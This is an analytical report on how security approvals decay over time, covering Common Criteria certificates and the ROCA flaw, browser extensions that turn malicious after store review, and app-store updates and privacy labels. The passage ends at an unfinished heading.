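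Twenty-five updates are too few to estimate how often maintenance works, but their scarcity may be the more important result. According to a note in sec-certs' published code, *Vulnerability analysis*, only about 40 certificates had both a vulnerability and any maintenance update. Vendors presumably fixed many of the other products through ordinary patches without updating the certificates. If so, their customers normally faced the patching dilemma. The study couldn't test this because certification documents don't record ordinary patches.

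The project recommends publishing the impact analysis reports and listing every vulnerability the vendor considered. A customer could then at least see whether a flaw was labeled "out of scope" because it was harmless or only because the vendor had drawn the boundary to exclude it.

### Who was affected by ROCA?

The ROCA flaw shows how hard it can be for customers to learn that a certificate's claim no longer holds. It concerned RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signing. An RSA key pair depends on two large secret prime numbers, p and q. Their product N is public, and the method is safe only if nobody can work out p and q from N.

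The German chipmaker Infineon supplied a software library that picked primes quickly by considering only those of a special form:

p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is the product of many small primes, while k and a are random numbers. If q has the same form with exponent b, dividing N by M leaves a remainder of 65537^(a+b) mod M. Few ordinary keys have this property, so anyone can recognise a vulnerable key from its public part. The pattern also leaves an attacker much less to guess, so for common key sizes they could recover the private key and forge the owner's signature.

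In 2017 researchers published the attack, which affected more than a billion devices. Infineon learned of the flaw before the public did, and large affected customers were supposed to receive a warning. In June 2017 an Austrian provider sent an incident memo to all EU member states. In it, the provider named two vulnerable smartcard products that another company had built on Infineon chips, and mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library.

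Estonia's national identity cards used the same library. The Estonian government did not realise this from the memo. It learned of the problem only at the start of September, shortly before local elections in which citizens could vote online with those cards.

The sec-certs researchers later tried to use the certificates to trace a path from the memo to the Estonian card. The two products named in the memo led them to two certified Infineon chips, and more than a hundred other certificates referred to those chips. The Estonian card wasn't among them, because it used a different certified chip with the same library. The software made the search faster, but someone first had to realise that the library was the common factor and look for every chip that contained version 1.02.013.

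Customers who looked for affected products after the announcement would have got very different answers depending on how they searched:

| Search method | Certificates found |
|---|---|
| Official portal, searching for "RSALib" | 3 |
| Official portal, searching for "1.02.013" | 32 |
| sec-certs, direct match to the published vulnerability | 16 |
| sec-certs, certificates that refer to vulnerable ones | 119 |

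The 119 are only candidates for investigation, because a certificate can mention a chip even if the product doesn't use the chip's faulty function. The project's 2026 slides report more than 50 affected certified products. If each certificate had included an accurate list of components, identifying the affected products would have largely meant looking up a version number.

### Certified products inside other certified products

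After ROCA, the same research group asked whether another flaw could spread as widely. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) mapped the references between 5,394 certified products. Two researchers labelled 400 references by meaning, and the team used these labels to train a classifier for the rest. The classifier distinguished references that indicated shared components from references to an earlier version of the same product, with an error rate of around 10%.

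About 62% of smartcards reused components from another certified product, compared with under 3% of products unrelated to smartcards. The difference reflects the fact that companies build smartcards in layers. One company certifies a chip, another adds an operating system and certifies the combination, and a third may add a passport application. Each laboratory can rely on the evaluation of the layer below, which saves a good deal of money but also passes on any mistakes in that evaluation.

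*Revisiting the analysis of references among Common Criteria certified products* (Janovský, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) concludes that at least 10% of the ecosystem relies on about a dozen certified components. The detailed figures in the 2024 version support this better for smartcards than for certified products in general. The ten most widely used components had 196 dependants, which made up less than 4% of all the products but 23% of the smartcards with valid certificates in November 2023. In the project's 2026 slides, which cover 5,780 products and 3,007 references, the share of active smartcards is 16%.

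The researchers then examined 15 groups of connected products and read the references leading to the most widely used component in each. They left out the largest group, with 707 products, because it was too big to examine by hand. In 170 of 245 cases (69%), the referring product contained the whole component, so a serious flaw would probably reach it. A flaw in a popular chip therefore seems likely to affect many products, as ROCA did.

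Old components add to the risk. The German and Dutch schemes require the oldest certificate in such a chain to be re-evaluated every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues found that about 1% of Dutch smartcard certificates relied on a component certificate older than that, compared with 23% of German ones, though unpublished re-assessments may explain part of the gap. Fourteen products used components whose certificates had already been archived when the products were certified. In one product line, the latest certificates were issued almost three years after the certificate for the smartcard inside was archived.

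### What the EU scheme changed

The EU has replaced its members' national schemes with a common one, EUCC. The first two certificates came from France in April 2025, according to ENISA's *First EUCC Cybersecurity Certificates Set Sails from France* (2025). The national schemes have not been able to issue new certificates since March 2026, as the certification company atsec notes in *One year of EUCC*.

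*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) limits a certificate to five years unless a national authority approves a longer period. Five years was already the usual term under Common Criteria, but the duties during that term are stricter. A vendor may use the certificate to sell only products that are "strictly identical" to the one certified, and must stop advertising the product as certified as soon as the certificate expires or the certification body suspends or withdraws it. Applicants must also describe how they handle and disclose vulnerabilities.

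Any EUCC label on a product must include a QR code leading to a page that shows whether the certificate is still valid. Customers can use it to discover a withdrawal, provided that they check again after buying. The advertising ban does little for an organisation that installed the product two years ago and has no reason to scan the code.

Under EUCC's 2025 amendment, a product that stays the same may also need re-assessment because threats change. If it passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the certification body should withdraw the certificate, and may issue another with a different scope. That last option needs watching because Janovsky and colleagues found that some vendors under the older schemes responded to a vulnerability by narrowing the certificate's scope instead of fixing the flaw.

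The most promising change lets a vendor have the laboratory assess its process for making and distributing patches as part of the original certification. EUCC's rules on assurance continuity, in the copy on the legal database Lexaris, then cover patches applied under that process. A vendor could send out an urgent patch first and have the laboratory examine it afterwards. But the assessment is optional, and a customer whose vendor left it out still faces the old dilemma.

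There is little evidence so far of how any of this works. ENISA's official list, *EU Cybersecurity Certificates*, had 74 entries at one point, and ENISA later showed 112. Of 24 early entries, 20 were for chips, smartcards or software that runs on them, and most of the rest were for network equipment. Two successive versions of one STMicroelectronics chip, A07 and A08, have separate entries. *EUCC Certificates* (2025), a list from the certification body TrustCB, gives exact product versions, such as "JCOP 7.0 R1.64.0.2", and the status of each certificate. None of the certificates is yet two years old, so the harder test will come when a serious flaw is found in a widely used EUCC-certified chip and the certification body has to decide whether to suspend the certificate.

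### Why slow evaluation suits smartcards

Smartcards dominate the early EUCC list because Common Criteria suits them. Its defenders can argue that the scheme's slowness does little harm when a product rarely changes, and that products that are hard to repair need its depth. A bank or government may issue millions of cards and be unable to replace the code in them cheaply. Attackers can also buy a card and spend months on it in their own laboratory. A thorough examination before release therefore makes more sense for smartcards than a quick one followed by weekly patches.

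In the model from the first section, if each release has a 1% chance of breaking the certified property, a product with one release a year would be out of compliance for an average of 2.5% of a certificate's five-year term, so the certificate is a reasonable guide to that product. With weekly releases, the average would be 64%, which makes the certificate a poor guide.

Reusing certified components lowers costs and also improves security. *Chain of trust* argues that smartcards benefit from independent evaluation of each layer, and that explicit references help people trace a flaw from one product to the next. The sec-certs researchers needed these references to list the 119 candidates for ROCA. Operating systems seldom rely on certified components, even though they contain far more code than smartcards.

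Critics can point out that ROCA occurred in the kind of product for which this system should work best. Later attacks on the same kind of product, Minerva and TPM-Fail, recovered secret keys from certified chips by measuring how long the chips took to produce signatures. Patel also recalls that researchers defeated a certified device for entering card PINs by cutting a small hole in its case and inserting a paperclip. Deep evaluation evidently misses some serious flaws. The available data can't show how many it catches, because laboratories keep their findings confidential and the smartcard industry reports few flaws publicly.

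The case for depth still seems sound for smartcards, if certification bodies also respond quickly when researchers discover new attacks. ROCA affected chips that had not changed since certification, so slower releases would not have helped. Estonia needed an accurate list of the components in its cards, and a warning that named the faulty library and every chip that contained it.

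## Browser extensions: reviewed once, updated silently

A bank card may run the same code for years, but a browser extension can change at any time without its user noticing. Extensions are small programs that people add to a web browser to block ads, fill in passwords or check grammar. The largest catalogue is Google's Chrome Web Store, which had nearly 200,000 active extensions in December 2025, according to *Two Heads are Better Than One* by Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass. Microsoft's separate store for its Edge browser has fewer than 28,000. Both companies vet extensions, and many users take a store listing as a sign that an extension is safe.

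### Permissions and automatic updates

Every extension includes a manifest, a file that lists its version number, components and the permissions it needs. Some permissions cover a browser feature, such as bookmarks or downloads, and others cover particular websites. An ad blocker has to read and alter almost any page, so it needs access to all websites. A malicious extension with the same access can record browsing history or steal passwords.

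Chrome warns users about the more intrusive permissions when they install an extension. According to Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle*, the browser then checks for new versions on startup and every few hours, and installs them once the extension is idle. WonderProxy found a five-hour interval in the browser's source code, and notes that ordinary users can't change it. Company administrators can pin an extension to a chosen version.

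An update normally interrupts the user only if it asks for more access. Google's *Permission warning guidelines* explain that when a new version adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. But Chrome skips the prompt if the user has already agreed to broader access, according to Oliver Dunk's reply in the developers' forum thread *Extension new permissions* (Lobanov, 2025). An ad blocker that can already read every page could therefore start sending those pages to a stranger without prompting its users.

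Developers have good reason to avoid the prompt. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, Maddock describes losing those users within days of an update, compared with an average of about 700 uninstalls a day. *You've Changed* (Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos, 2020) points out that a developer can avoid later prompts by requesting unnecessary permissions at the start. This is useful both to developers planning new features and to those planning an attack.

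### What Google checks

Google reviews Chrome extensions when developers submit them, then re-examines published ones periodically and when users report a problem. Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* describes a single review system for all submissions, whatever the developer's record or the number of users. Reviewers may look more closely at new developers, risky permissions and significant code changes. Most reviews take a few days.

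The depth of these reviews is less clear. Google's *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* (2024) says that machine-learning systems first scan each extension for suspicious behaviour. A person then examines its images, description and public policies, all of which the developer prepared for the public. Depending on the results, Google may then review the code more thoroughly. After publication, it periodically compares what the extension does with its stated purpose.

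In principle, then, each new version gets its own approval, which is an advantage over Common Criteria. But Google has to review them very quickly. Pantelaios and colleagues saw about 450 new or updated extensions a day between 2014 and 2020, and more than 90% of them were updates. In April 2026, Benz (2026, *PSA*) told developers that a surge in new extensions was also delaying approvals for updates. By August, according to Bay (2026, *Chrome Web Store updates*), Google had brought review times back to normal and set a default limit of two extensions per publisher.

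Since April 2022 some extensions have also carried "Featured" and "Verified" badges. Google awards these to extensions that follow its technical recommendations and meet a high standard of design, but it doesn't mention rechecking a badge after an update in its description of the review process. Bay announced that Google would end the "Featured" badge later in 2026 because higher standards across the store had made it less informative.

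User ratings are a poor guide to an extension's safety, although Bay recommends them as the strongest signal of its quality. Bay says ratings will now reflect recent reviews more, which is an improvement because users learn little about a new version from praise for an old one. But *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) found that about half of malicious extensions had no rating. The rest had a median rating of 4.997 out of 5, compared with 5 for extensions with no known problem.

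### ShadyPanda

In December 2025, Koi Security described a group it called ShadyPanda, which had spent seven years building an audience for its extensions. The Hacker News (2025) reports that five of the extensions started as legitimate programs and attracted about 300,000 installs. One of them, Clean Master, was featured and verified. The five had worked normally since 2018, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*.

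In mid-2024 an update added a backdoor to the extensions. Once an hour, each one downloaded whatever code the attackers had prepared and ran it with full access to the browser. They recorded every website visit, sent out encrypted browsing histories and collected details that could identify the user's browser. After the update, the attackers could change what the extensions did without submitting anything for review, which is also a problem for app stores.

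Headlines reported 4.3 million infected users. Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) attributes 300,000 of these to the five backdoored extensions and 4 million to five spyware extensions from the same publisher in Edge's store. One of the spyware extensions, WeTab, had 3 million installs. The evidence that a clean extension turned malicious is clearest for the five backdoored extensions, which account for about 7% of the users.

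The badge harmed those users by helping the attackers gain an audience. A company that had pinned Clean Master to an earlier version would have avoided the backdoor. Google's review had a good opportunity to catch it, since a long-established extension had suddenly gained the ability to run any code its publisher chose.

### Dormant code in ModHeader

ModHeader is a developers' tool for changing the technical information that a browser exchanges with websites. It had about 1.6 million installs on Chrome and Edge in July 2026, when both stores removed it. The security firm Stripe OLT had found that version 7.0.18 contained code to collect and upload the addresses of the sites a user visited.

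Accounts differ on whether this code ever ran. TechRadar's *Experts get Google, Microsoft to pull trusted ModHeader with 1.6 million installs* says it sent out visited domains every day. ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension After Hidden Code Found* (2026) says the collection was switched off and there was no evidence of data leaving. The second account is more convincing because, according to Smith's *ModHeader Malware Warning*, the upload code worked only for entries on a list, and the list was empty in the version researchers examined. Smith adds that the extension did report installs and updates, and stored details of real web requests on the user's computer.

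Dormant code gets past most of the checks described so far. The file was genuine and carried the store's signature. Cybersecurity News notes that the extension's broad permissions were normal for a tool of its kind, so users had no reason to suspect them. Google periodically compares what an extension does with its stated purpose, but this would also find little if the code isn't running. To find dormant code, someone has to read the extension's code, preferably the changes since the previous version.

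### Which extensions turned bad, and which started bad

Extensions can become malicious in several ways. Pantelaios and colleagues describe HoverZoom, a picture magnifier that began stealing user data in 2013. In 2018 attackers took over the developer account of the file-sharing service Mega and sent its users an update that stole the keys to their cryptocurrency wallets. Some developers sell their extensions, which gives the buyers access to the existing users. Chaudhry and colleagues cite Particle, whose buyer immediately turned it into adware in 2017. Other developers keep their extensions but accept payment to add someone else's advertising or tracking code. In 2019 the developer of an extension with 17,000 users did this, exposing them to malicious advertisements for more than two weeks before the extension was removed.

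A store could reasonably use a change in a publisher's name to decide which updates to review first, but it would be a poor reason to block an update. Chaudhry and colleagues found that 20% of malicious Chrome extensions had changed their publisher's name, compared with 11% of all extensions. But malicious extensions are rare in their data, so only 235 of the 23,033 extensions with a changed name were malicious, or about 1%. Some honest publishers presumably rebrand. Checking for name changes can also miss stolen accounts, since a thief has no need to change the name.

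Most published totals combine these cases with extensions that were harmful from the start. The largest study of repeated abuse is *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024). The table lists it with the other counts.

| Source | What it counts | When the extensions went bad |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security on ShadyPanda | 4.3 million users | After years of normal operation for 300,000; less clear for the rest |
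| Pantelaios and colleagues | 143 malicious extensions | Probably through updates in most cases |
| Moreno and colleagues | 100,957 extensions in groups with a known offender | Probably at submission in most cases |
| Hsu and colleagues | 346 million users of problem extensions | Mixed, and some never changed at all |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 11 malicious extensions still on Edge | Not separated |

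Moreno and colleagues downloaded 366,617 extensions over the four years to March 2024 and recorded which ones Google had taken down. They converted each extension's manifest and browser commands into a numerical summary, then grouped extensions with similar summaries. They treated a whole group as infringing if Google had taken down any member. By this measure, 86% of infringing extensions closely resembled something Google had already removed. An extension that copies a removed one was probably already infringing when it was first published. However, the researchers compared only the latest versions, so some extensions may have become copies later.

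These figures cover much more than malware. In the largest groups, 83% of the extensions changed the new-tab page, often just to show a different wallpaper. In June 2021, Google banned publishers from flooding the store with near-identical extensions, so any published earlier didn't break that rule at the time. The grouping also makes mistakes. It was right on 83% of the 220 pairs of extensions that the researchers had labelled by hand. The 86% is therefore good evidence that Google failed to recognise repeated material, but weak evidence of how often trusted extensions become harmful.

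Hsu and colleagues followed 184 extensions in which other researchers had found exploitable security flaws in 2021. Two years later, 116 were still in the store, and 78 of those still had the flaw because they had received no update. That is 42% of the original group, which the paper's abstract rounds up to half. The share still in the store with a flaw may be higher, because some of the updates to the other extensions may not have fixed it. The 78 extensions still had more than 450,000 users.

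These developers were mostly careless rather than malicious, and their extensions became less safe in the same way as the certified products with newly published flaws in the last section. Reviewing every update would not have caught the 78 extensions, because they had no updates to review. Nearly 60% of the extensions in the store in February 2023 had never been updated.

### Did fewer than 1% of installs contain malware?

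In June 2024 Google wrote that "less than 1% of all installs" from its store that year included malware. Hsu and colleagues had found that 346 million users installed a problem extension in about three years. Both numbers could be right, because the first is a share of installs in one year and the second is a count of users over about three.

Hsu and colleagues' total combines 280 million users of malicious extensions, 63 million users of extensions that broke other store policies, and 3 million users of extensions with security flaws. It adds up how many users each extension had when Google removed it, or in May 2023 if it was still available, so somebody with three of these extensions counts three times. Google counted installs rather than users, covered only malware, and gave a percentage without the total it was based on.

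Even with the comparison limited to malware, the figures are hard to reconcile. If 280 million were under 1% of installs, people would have installed extensions more than 28 billion times in those three years, but all Chrome extensions had about 1.6 billion active users in 2023. Perhaps malware was more common in the earlier period, or Google didn't count much of the malware it later removed.

The second explanation is probably at least part of the answer. Google's figure covered only malware the company had found by 20 June 2024. Moreno and colleagues estimate that the median malicious extension lasts 282 days in the store, so most of those published that spring would still have been undiscovered when Google wrote its post. The independent study has the same weakness, since it takes its malware labels from Google's removals. Google could settle much of this by publishing the number of installs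 behind the percentage and revising the figure a year later.

### Comparing each update with the version before

The update delta is the difference between two successive versions of a program. It is a sensible place to look for signs that an extension has turned malicious, because a reviewer can ignore the unchanged parts. Pantelaios and colleagues tested this idea on 922,684 versions of 209,653 Chrome extensions, collected from January 2014 to April 2020.

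The researchers began by looking for extensions that had become malicious. A sudden drop in ratings was one clue, especially if reviewers had started using words such as "malware" or "hijack". After checking that an update had come out around the same time, the researchers read the code changes in some 200 candidates. This took two months, and they found 45 malicious extensions.

They then listed which of 55 commonly abused commands appeared in each update's new code. These included commands for reading cookies, searching the browsing history and inserting a script into a page. Software grouped together updates whose lists differed by no more than three commands, and the researchers inspected any group that contained one of the 45. If a calendar and a PDF converter from unrelated developers both added code that reads the browsing history and injects advertisements, the two updates would probably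 land in the same group.

The groups led to 145 suspects, of which 143 were malicious. Google's store still offered 64 of them, with about 2.5 million users in total. Only nine of the 143 had user comments suggesting anything suspicious, so a search based on reviews alone would have missed most of them. The malicious versions stayed online for 99 days on average. Many disappeared within a week, but the rest could last for months.

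Only two of the 145 flagged extensions were false alarms, but the researchers don't know how many malicious ones they missed. They checked 100 extensions from groups with no known malicious extensions and found nothing wrong, but a sample of that size can't rule out a malicious rate of up to about 3% in those groups. Not all of the 143 malicious extensions had been trustworthy before the update. One group of 13 appeared to have no legitimate function.

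The method has several blind spots. About 57% of the extensions had only one version, so there was no update to compare. The method also can't detect a new kind of attack until someone finds the first example. Attackers can also hide code inside a copy of a popular programming library. The researchers found 221,118 files labelled as one such library, jQuery, and could match only 33,890 of them to an official version. They think most of the others were harmless customised copies, but couldn't rule out malicious ones.

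An update-delta check might have flagged the ShadyPanda backdoor if an earlier attack had used similar commands. It also has an advantage in cases like ModHeader because it examines code whether or not the code runs. A store could apply the check more thoroughly than outsiders can, since the store has every version and can compare them before users receive the update.

### How quickly do the detectors go out of date?

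A detector reflects what its makers knew when they built it, so it can go out of date too. Pantelaios and colleagues didn't measure how fast theirs would. A fair test would be to build the detector from extensions published up to a certain month, then count the malicious updates it caught in each later month.

There are reasons to expect fairly rapid decay. In November 2020, seven months after the data ended, Google released new technical rules that changed which commands extensions could use, including one on the list of 55 for intercepting web traffic. Finding fresh examples is also slow. The researchers searched user reviews for another 30 days and found no new malicious extensions. When Chaudhry and colleagues reused the list for a related purpose, they added 51 commands that they had seen in malware. These additions are weak evidence of decay, because they include commands for choosing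 a random number or replacing text, which appear in a great many harmless programs.

A store that relied on antivirus companies for new examples of malicious extensions would get very few. Moreno and colleagues searched VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs, for 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled as malware. VirusTotal had no record of 95% of them, and it had records of another 3% but no antivirus program had flagged them.

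Moreno and colleagues found a lot of copied code, which is the best argument that detectors last longer. If attackers keep resubmitting the same code, a detector can use old examples to catch new malicious extensions for years. But attackers may reuse code only because the store doesn't check for it. Once it does, they will have a reason to rewrite their code, and the detector will go out of date faster than past data suggests.

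### Removal from one store doesn't carry over to another

Google can revoke an approval much more forcefully than an auditor or certification body can. When it finds malware, it removes the extension from the store and disables it in every copy of Chrome, and users can't turn it back on. It acts more slowly on less serious violations. For a minor one, the developer usually has 7 to 30 days to fix the problem. During that time, existing users aren't told, and new users can still install the extension. After an ordinary takedown, existing users find out only if the violation is still unresolved after several weeks. Chrome then disables the extension, but users can turn it back on.

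When Google finds a violation in one extension, it doesn't always act on others in its store with the same code. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot tools with the same background code. Google removed three of them for policy violations in January, February and March 2023, although none had changed in the meantime. In another group, a malicious cryptocurrency wallet had the same code as a harmless extension called G-Eye, which lacked two permissions the code needed to work. One of those permissions, "activeTab", triggers no warning, so an update that added it would not necessarily alert anyone.

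The gap between stores is wider. Microsoft removed ModHeader on 3 July 2026 and Google followed on 10 July, according to ThreatCluster's *ModHeader Extension Removed for Covert Data Collection*. Microsoft was slower with ShadyPanda. When Koi's findings came out, Google had already removed the malicious Chrome extensions, but one in Edge's store still listed 3 million installs, according to Cybersecurity Help's *ShadyPanda malware operation infects millions through browser extensions*.

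To measure this gap, Chaudhry and colleagues started with about 6,000 extensions that appeared in both the Chrome and Edge stores. They selected those that Google had at some point removed as malware, compared the code of the two versions, and examined the closest matches by hand. Thirteen of the Edge versions were malicious. Eleven were still available when the study period ended in March 2025, on average 551 days after Google had removed their Chrome counterparts. They had almost 134,000 users.

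One extension was a screen recorder advertised to "privacy-conscious users". Every two days it collected the cookies that keep people logged in to Facebook and sent them to an outside server. Google removed the Chrome version in August 2024. The developer then updated the Edge version twice without removing the code that stole the cookies, and that version stayed available for more than a year.

The 551-day average comes from 11 extensions that Microsoft had failed to catch, so it isn't an estimate of how long malware usually lasts on Edge. A broader count shows that Microsoft catches some of it. Of 63 Edge extensions whose Chrome versions Google had removed for malware, 26 were also gone from Edge and 37 were still available. Some of the 37 may be harmless, since the Edge and Chrome versions can differ.

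When the researchers reported seven extensions to Microsoft in December 2025, Microsoft confirmed and removed five within a day. This suggests that Microsoft could recognise the malware but hadn't looked for it. Google publishes its reasons for many removals, so Microsoft could monitor them and automatically check the matching extensions in the Edge store. Google can't easily do the same, because the Edge store doesn't give reasons for removals.

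But copying Google's removals without checking them would be a mistake. The researchers found 104 extensions that Google had removed as malware at some point and that had also returned to its store after a removal. In seven of the pairs they examined by hand, they couldn't confirm anything malicious in the Chrome version that Google had labelled as malware. Google repeatedly removed and reinstated one extension, which unblocks a Chinese video site, without any change of version. It removed the extension again in July 2024 without giving a reason, and labelled it malware the following March, although the code had not changed since July.

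## App stores: approved apps and labels that stay the same

Like browser extensions, phone apps can turn harmful after approval, but the companies that approve them have more control over them afterward. Apple's App Store has more than 850 million visitors a week, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). Google Play is the main store for Android phones. Both companies check apps before publishing them, and Google can also scan and remove apps on users' phones. Both stores display privacy labels, in which developers declare what data an app collects. Researchers can use these labels to help measure decay by recording them every week and checking whether they change when the app does.

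### What the reviewer sees

A developer submits an app as a package containing its program, images and other files, with a written description. Apple scans the package for malware, and a person reviews the app. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require developers to describe every new feature specifically, supply a working login and turn on any servers the app needs, so the reviewer can try everything. Apple also uses software to flag potentially problematic changes in updates. Google says it runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, uses AI to help its reviewers find malicious patterns, and rechecks apps after publication.

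Reviewers can examine an app's package and watch how the app behaves during the review. But many apps depend on servers, which can send different content or settings the next day. An approved app can become harmful if reviewers miss a harmful update, if the app later downloads harmful code, or if its developer turns on a hidden feature from a server.

### A malicious update to iRecorder

iRecorder, an Android app for recording the phone's screen, appeared on Google Play on 19 September 2021. The security company ESET found nothing harmful in the original app. In August 2022 an update, most likely version 1.3.8, added spyware. Every 15 minutes the app contacted the attackers' server for instructions. It could record sound through the microphone, a minute at a time, and upload photos, documents and other files from the phone's download folder. The app had more than 50,000 installs by March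 2023. Google removed it after ESET reported it that year.

The spyware was in the app package, so Google's reviewers could have examined it. The first malicious version of iRecorder contained unmodified code from AhMyth, a spying program that anyone can download. ESET had already reported an AhMyth-based app on Google Play in 2019, which had passed Google's vetting twice. Comparing the new version of iRecorder with the previous one might well have exposed the AhMyth code.

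Users had little chance of noticing the spyware, because it needed no permissions beyond the microphone and file access that a screen recorder already requires. Anyone who had installed the harmless version could receive the malicious one through an automatic update. The number of people exposed was lower than the 50,000 installs, because some had presumably deleted the app before August 2022.

ESET found no evidence of whether the developer had planned the attack from the start or somebody else had inserted the code. The developer's other apps on Google Play were clean. ESET mentions a partial defence. Since version 11, Android can withdraw permissions from apps that the user hasn't opened for several months, but this doesn't protect people who still use the app.

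### Code and settings that arrive after approval

In August 2023 Google described a technique it called versioning, in which a developer gets a harmless app approved and then changes it from an outside server (quoted in Paganini, 2023, *Attackers use dynamic code loading to bypass Google Play store’s malware detections*). The usual method is dynamic code loading, in which the installed app downloads and runs more code. Google's example was SharkBot, which steals banking details. The versions on Google Play had reduced functions, which helped them pass review, and they downloaded the rest after installation.

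MITRE uses "versioning" more broadly, to include malicious updates sent through the store itself, so iRecorder fits MITRE's definition but not Google's. The difference matters for prevention, because Google had a chance to inspect iRecorder's spyware before any user received it. SharkBot's harmful code wasn't in the package, so a reviewer could at best have noticed that the app could load outside code.

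Both stores restrict this practice. Under Google's *Device and Network Abuse* policy, apps may update themselves only through Google Play and may not download executable code from anywhere else. The policy exempts code that runs inside an interpreter, such as the JavaScript on a web page shown within the app, as long as it doesn't enable other violations. Apple bans downloaded code that adds or changes features, with a narrow exception for apps that teach programming. Google's exception would be hard to drop because so many apps display web pages, but it allows an app's behaviour to change without another review.

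A developer can also change how an app behaves without sending it new code. Suppose a calculator app contains a hidden betting screen, and each time it opens it loads a setting from a server that controls which screen appears. The developer sets it to the calculator during the review and switches it to betting a week later. A reviewer who only tried the app would see a calculator, though one who read all the code might find the betting screen. Pinning wouldn't help, because the package and its content hash stay the same.

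Apple bans hidden and dormant features, and it requires servers to be running during review, which makes some of these features easier to find. But a dishonest developer can still set up a server to give the reviewer one answer and later give users another. Banning all remote switches for features would do more harm than good, because honest developers use them to introduce a feature gradually or to turn off a faulty one within minutes.

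Attackers can combine these methods. After the update put spyware into iRecorder, instructions from the server set which types of file it stole and how long each recording lasted. The instructions listed 18 commands, but the app had working code for only six.

### How many apps change after approval?

Apple publishes the closest thing to a count, and its 2024 figures are in *The App Store prevented more than $9 billion in fraudulent transactions* (2025).

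| Apple's App Store | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | over 7.7 million | over 9.1 million |
| Submissions rejected | over 1.9 million | over 2 million |
| Rejected for hidden or undocumented features | over 43,000 | over 22,000 |
| Apps removed for "bait-and-switch" | over 17,000 | nearly 59,000 |

Apple rejected nearly 800,000 updates in 2025, so it doesn't automatically accept new versions of approved apps. But the number of rejections is a poor measure of how many attacks Apple stopped, because it also rejects apps that crash or contain placeholder text.

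The apps that Apple removed for bait-and-switch in 2025 are more relevant. Apple had approved them as ordinary games or utilities, and their developers then modified them to commit financial fraud. Apple removed roughly one such app for every 120 submissions it approved that year. The true number must be higher, since Apple can only count the apps it caught.

It is less clear whether the problem more than tripled in a year. Apple may have become better at finding these apps, and it described the category differently in 2024, as risky software disguised as something innocuous. The 59,000 removals are also consistent with ESET's remark that cases like iRecorder are rare. ESET was referring to a legitimate app that turned malicious after almost a year, whereas many of the apps Apple removed were probably fraudulent from the start and behaved well only until they passed review.

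Google's published figures mostly concern apps that never reached users. Google (2026) reported that it kept more than 1.75 million rule-breaking apps off Google Play in 2025, down from 2.28 million in 2023 (Google, *How we fought bad apps and bad actors in 2023*, 2024). Google takes its recent figures as a sign that its defences discourage attackers, but a lower count could also mean that it missed more rule-breaking apps. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how many apps were submitted or later removed.

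### Labels that rarely change

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to provide a privacy label when they release a new app or update an existing one. A label can state that the developer uses data to track people across other companies' apps and websites, collects data linked to their identity, or collects data not linked to it. A developer can instead choose "Data Not Collected". *Honesty is the Best Policy* (Ali, Balash and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers fill in the labels themselves and Apple does not validate them.

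Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding iOS Privacy Nutrition Labels*, followed 137,088 apps that received their first label in April 2021. Over the next 28 weeks, developers updated 59,555 of these apps but changed only 7,884 labels. Even if every changed label belonged to an updated app, about 87% of the updated apps kept their original label.

Balash, Ali and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store*, tracked the whole store for longer, taking 50 nearly weekly snapshots of about 1.6 million apps between July 2021 and October 2022. By the end, 1,110,448 apps had labels, and the researchers had seen only 18,698 apps change the main types of data use on theirs, so about 98% had made no such change. This percentage slightly overstates how stable the labels were, because some apps had received theirs only recently and the count excludes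 finer changes, such as adding location to a list of collected data.

Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues extended these records in *Because I didn't touch these and even don't know why I should* (2026). Of the 926,240 apps in the store in October 2024, 51,364 (5.5%) had changed their labels in any way since July 2021, most of them only once. They made up 6.6% of the apps with labels. By November 2025, the share of all apps that had changed their labels had risen to 7.4% according to the paper's chart, or 9.6% according to its text.

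When developers did revise a label, they usually declared more data collection. About 42% of the changes added tracking, and 27% replaced "Data Not Collected" with some form of collection. Changes became more common from mid-2023, when Apple began announcing privacy manifests. In these files, the makers of ready-made software components list the data their components collect. Between May 2023 and January 2024, the share of apps that had ever changed their labels rose from 2.9% to 5.2%. The timing suggests that developers respond when Apple brings up privacy, although the study can't rule out other causes.

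### Why developers leave them alone

To find out why labels stay the same, Alsahdi and colleagues emailed the developers of 5,000 apps with changed labels and 2,000 with unchanged ones. They received 128 usable replies, a response rate of 1.8%, and interviewed 19 of the developers between July and December 2025. With so few replies, the results could be heavily biased, and most of those who replied worked alone or for small companies. The answers are better evidence of the kinds of problems developers face than of how common each one is.

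Some developers had a good reason to leave their labels alone, because they collected no data or hadn't changed what they collected. Others saw no need to look at the label again, or thought they didn't have to declare data handled by outside companies. Developers who had changed their labels often did so after adding or removing advertising or analytics tools, which measure how people use an app. One had switched to targeted advertisements because they paid better.

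The interviews also revealed practical obstacles. Many apps include components from advertising or analytics companies, and developers can't easily see what data these components send. Developers fill in the label on an Apple website, separately from the tools they use to build the app, so updating the code doesn't prompt them to update the label. In larger companies, programmers, managers and lawyers may share the work without anyone understanding all of it. One developer who maintained several apps focused on the most popular and suspected that the labels on the others were out of date.

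Most of the developers had no formal way to check a label's accuracy, and some treated Apple's approval as a check. One said that after approval "we just assume it's good to go". But Ali and colleagues report that Apple doesn't validate the labels. If so, these developers are relying on a review that never took place, and users who see the label in an official store may reasonably assume that somebody has checked it.

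### When is an unchanged label wrong?

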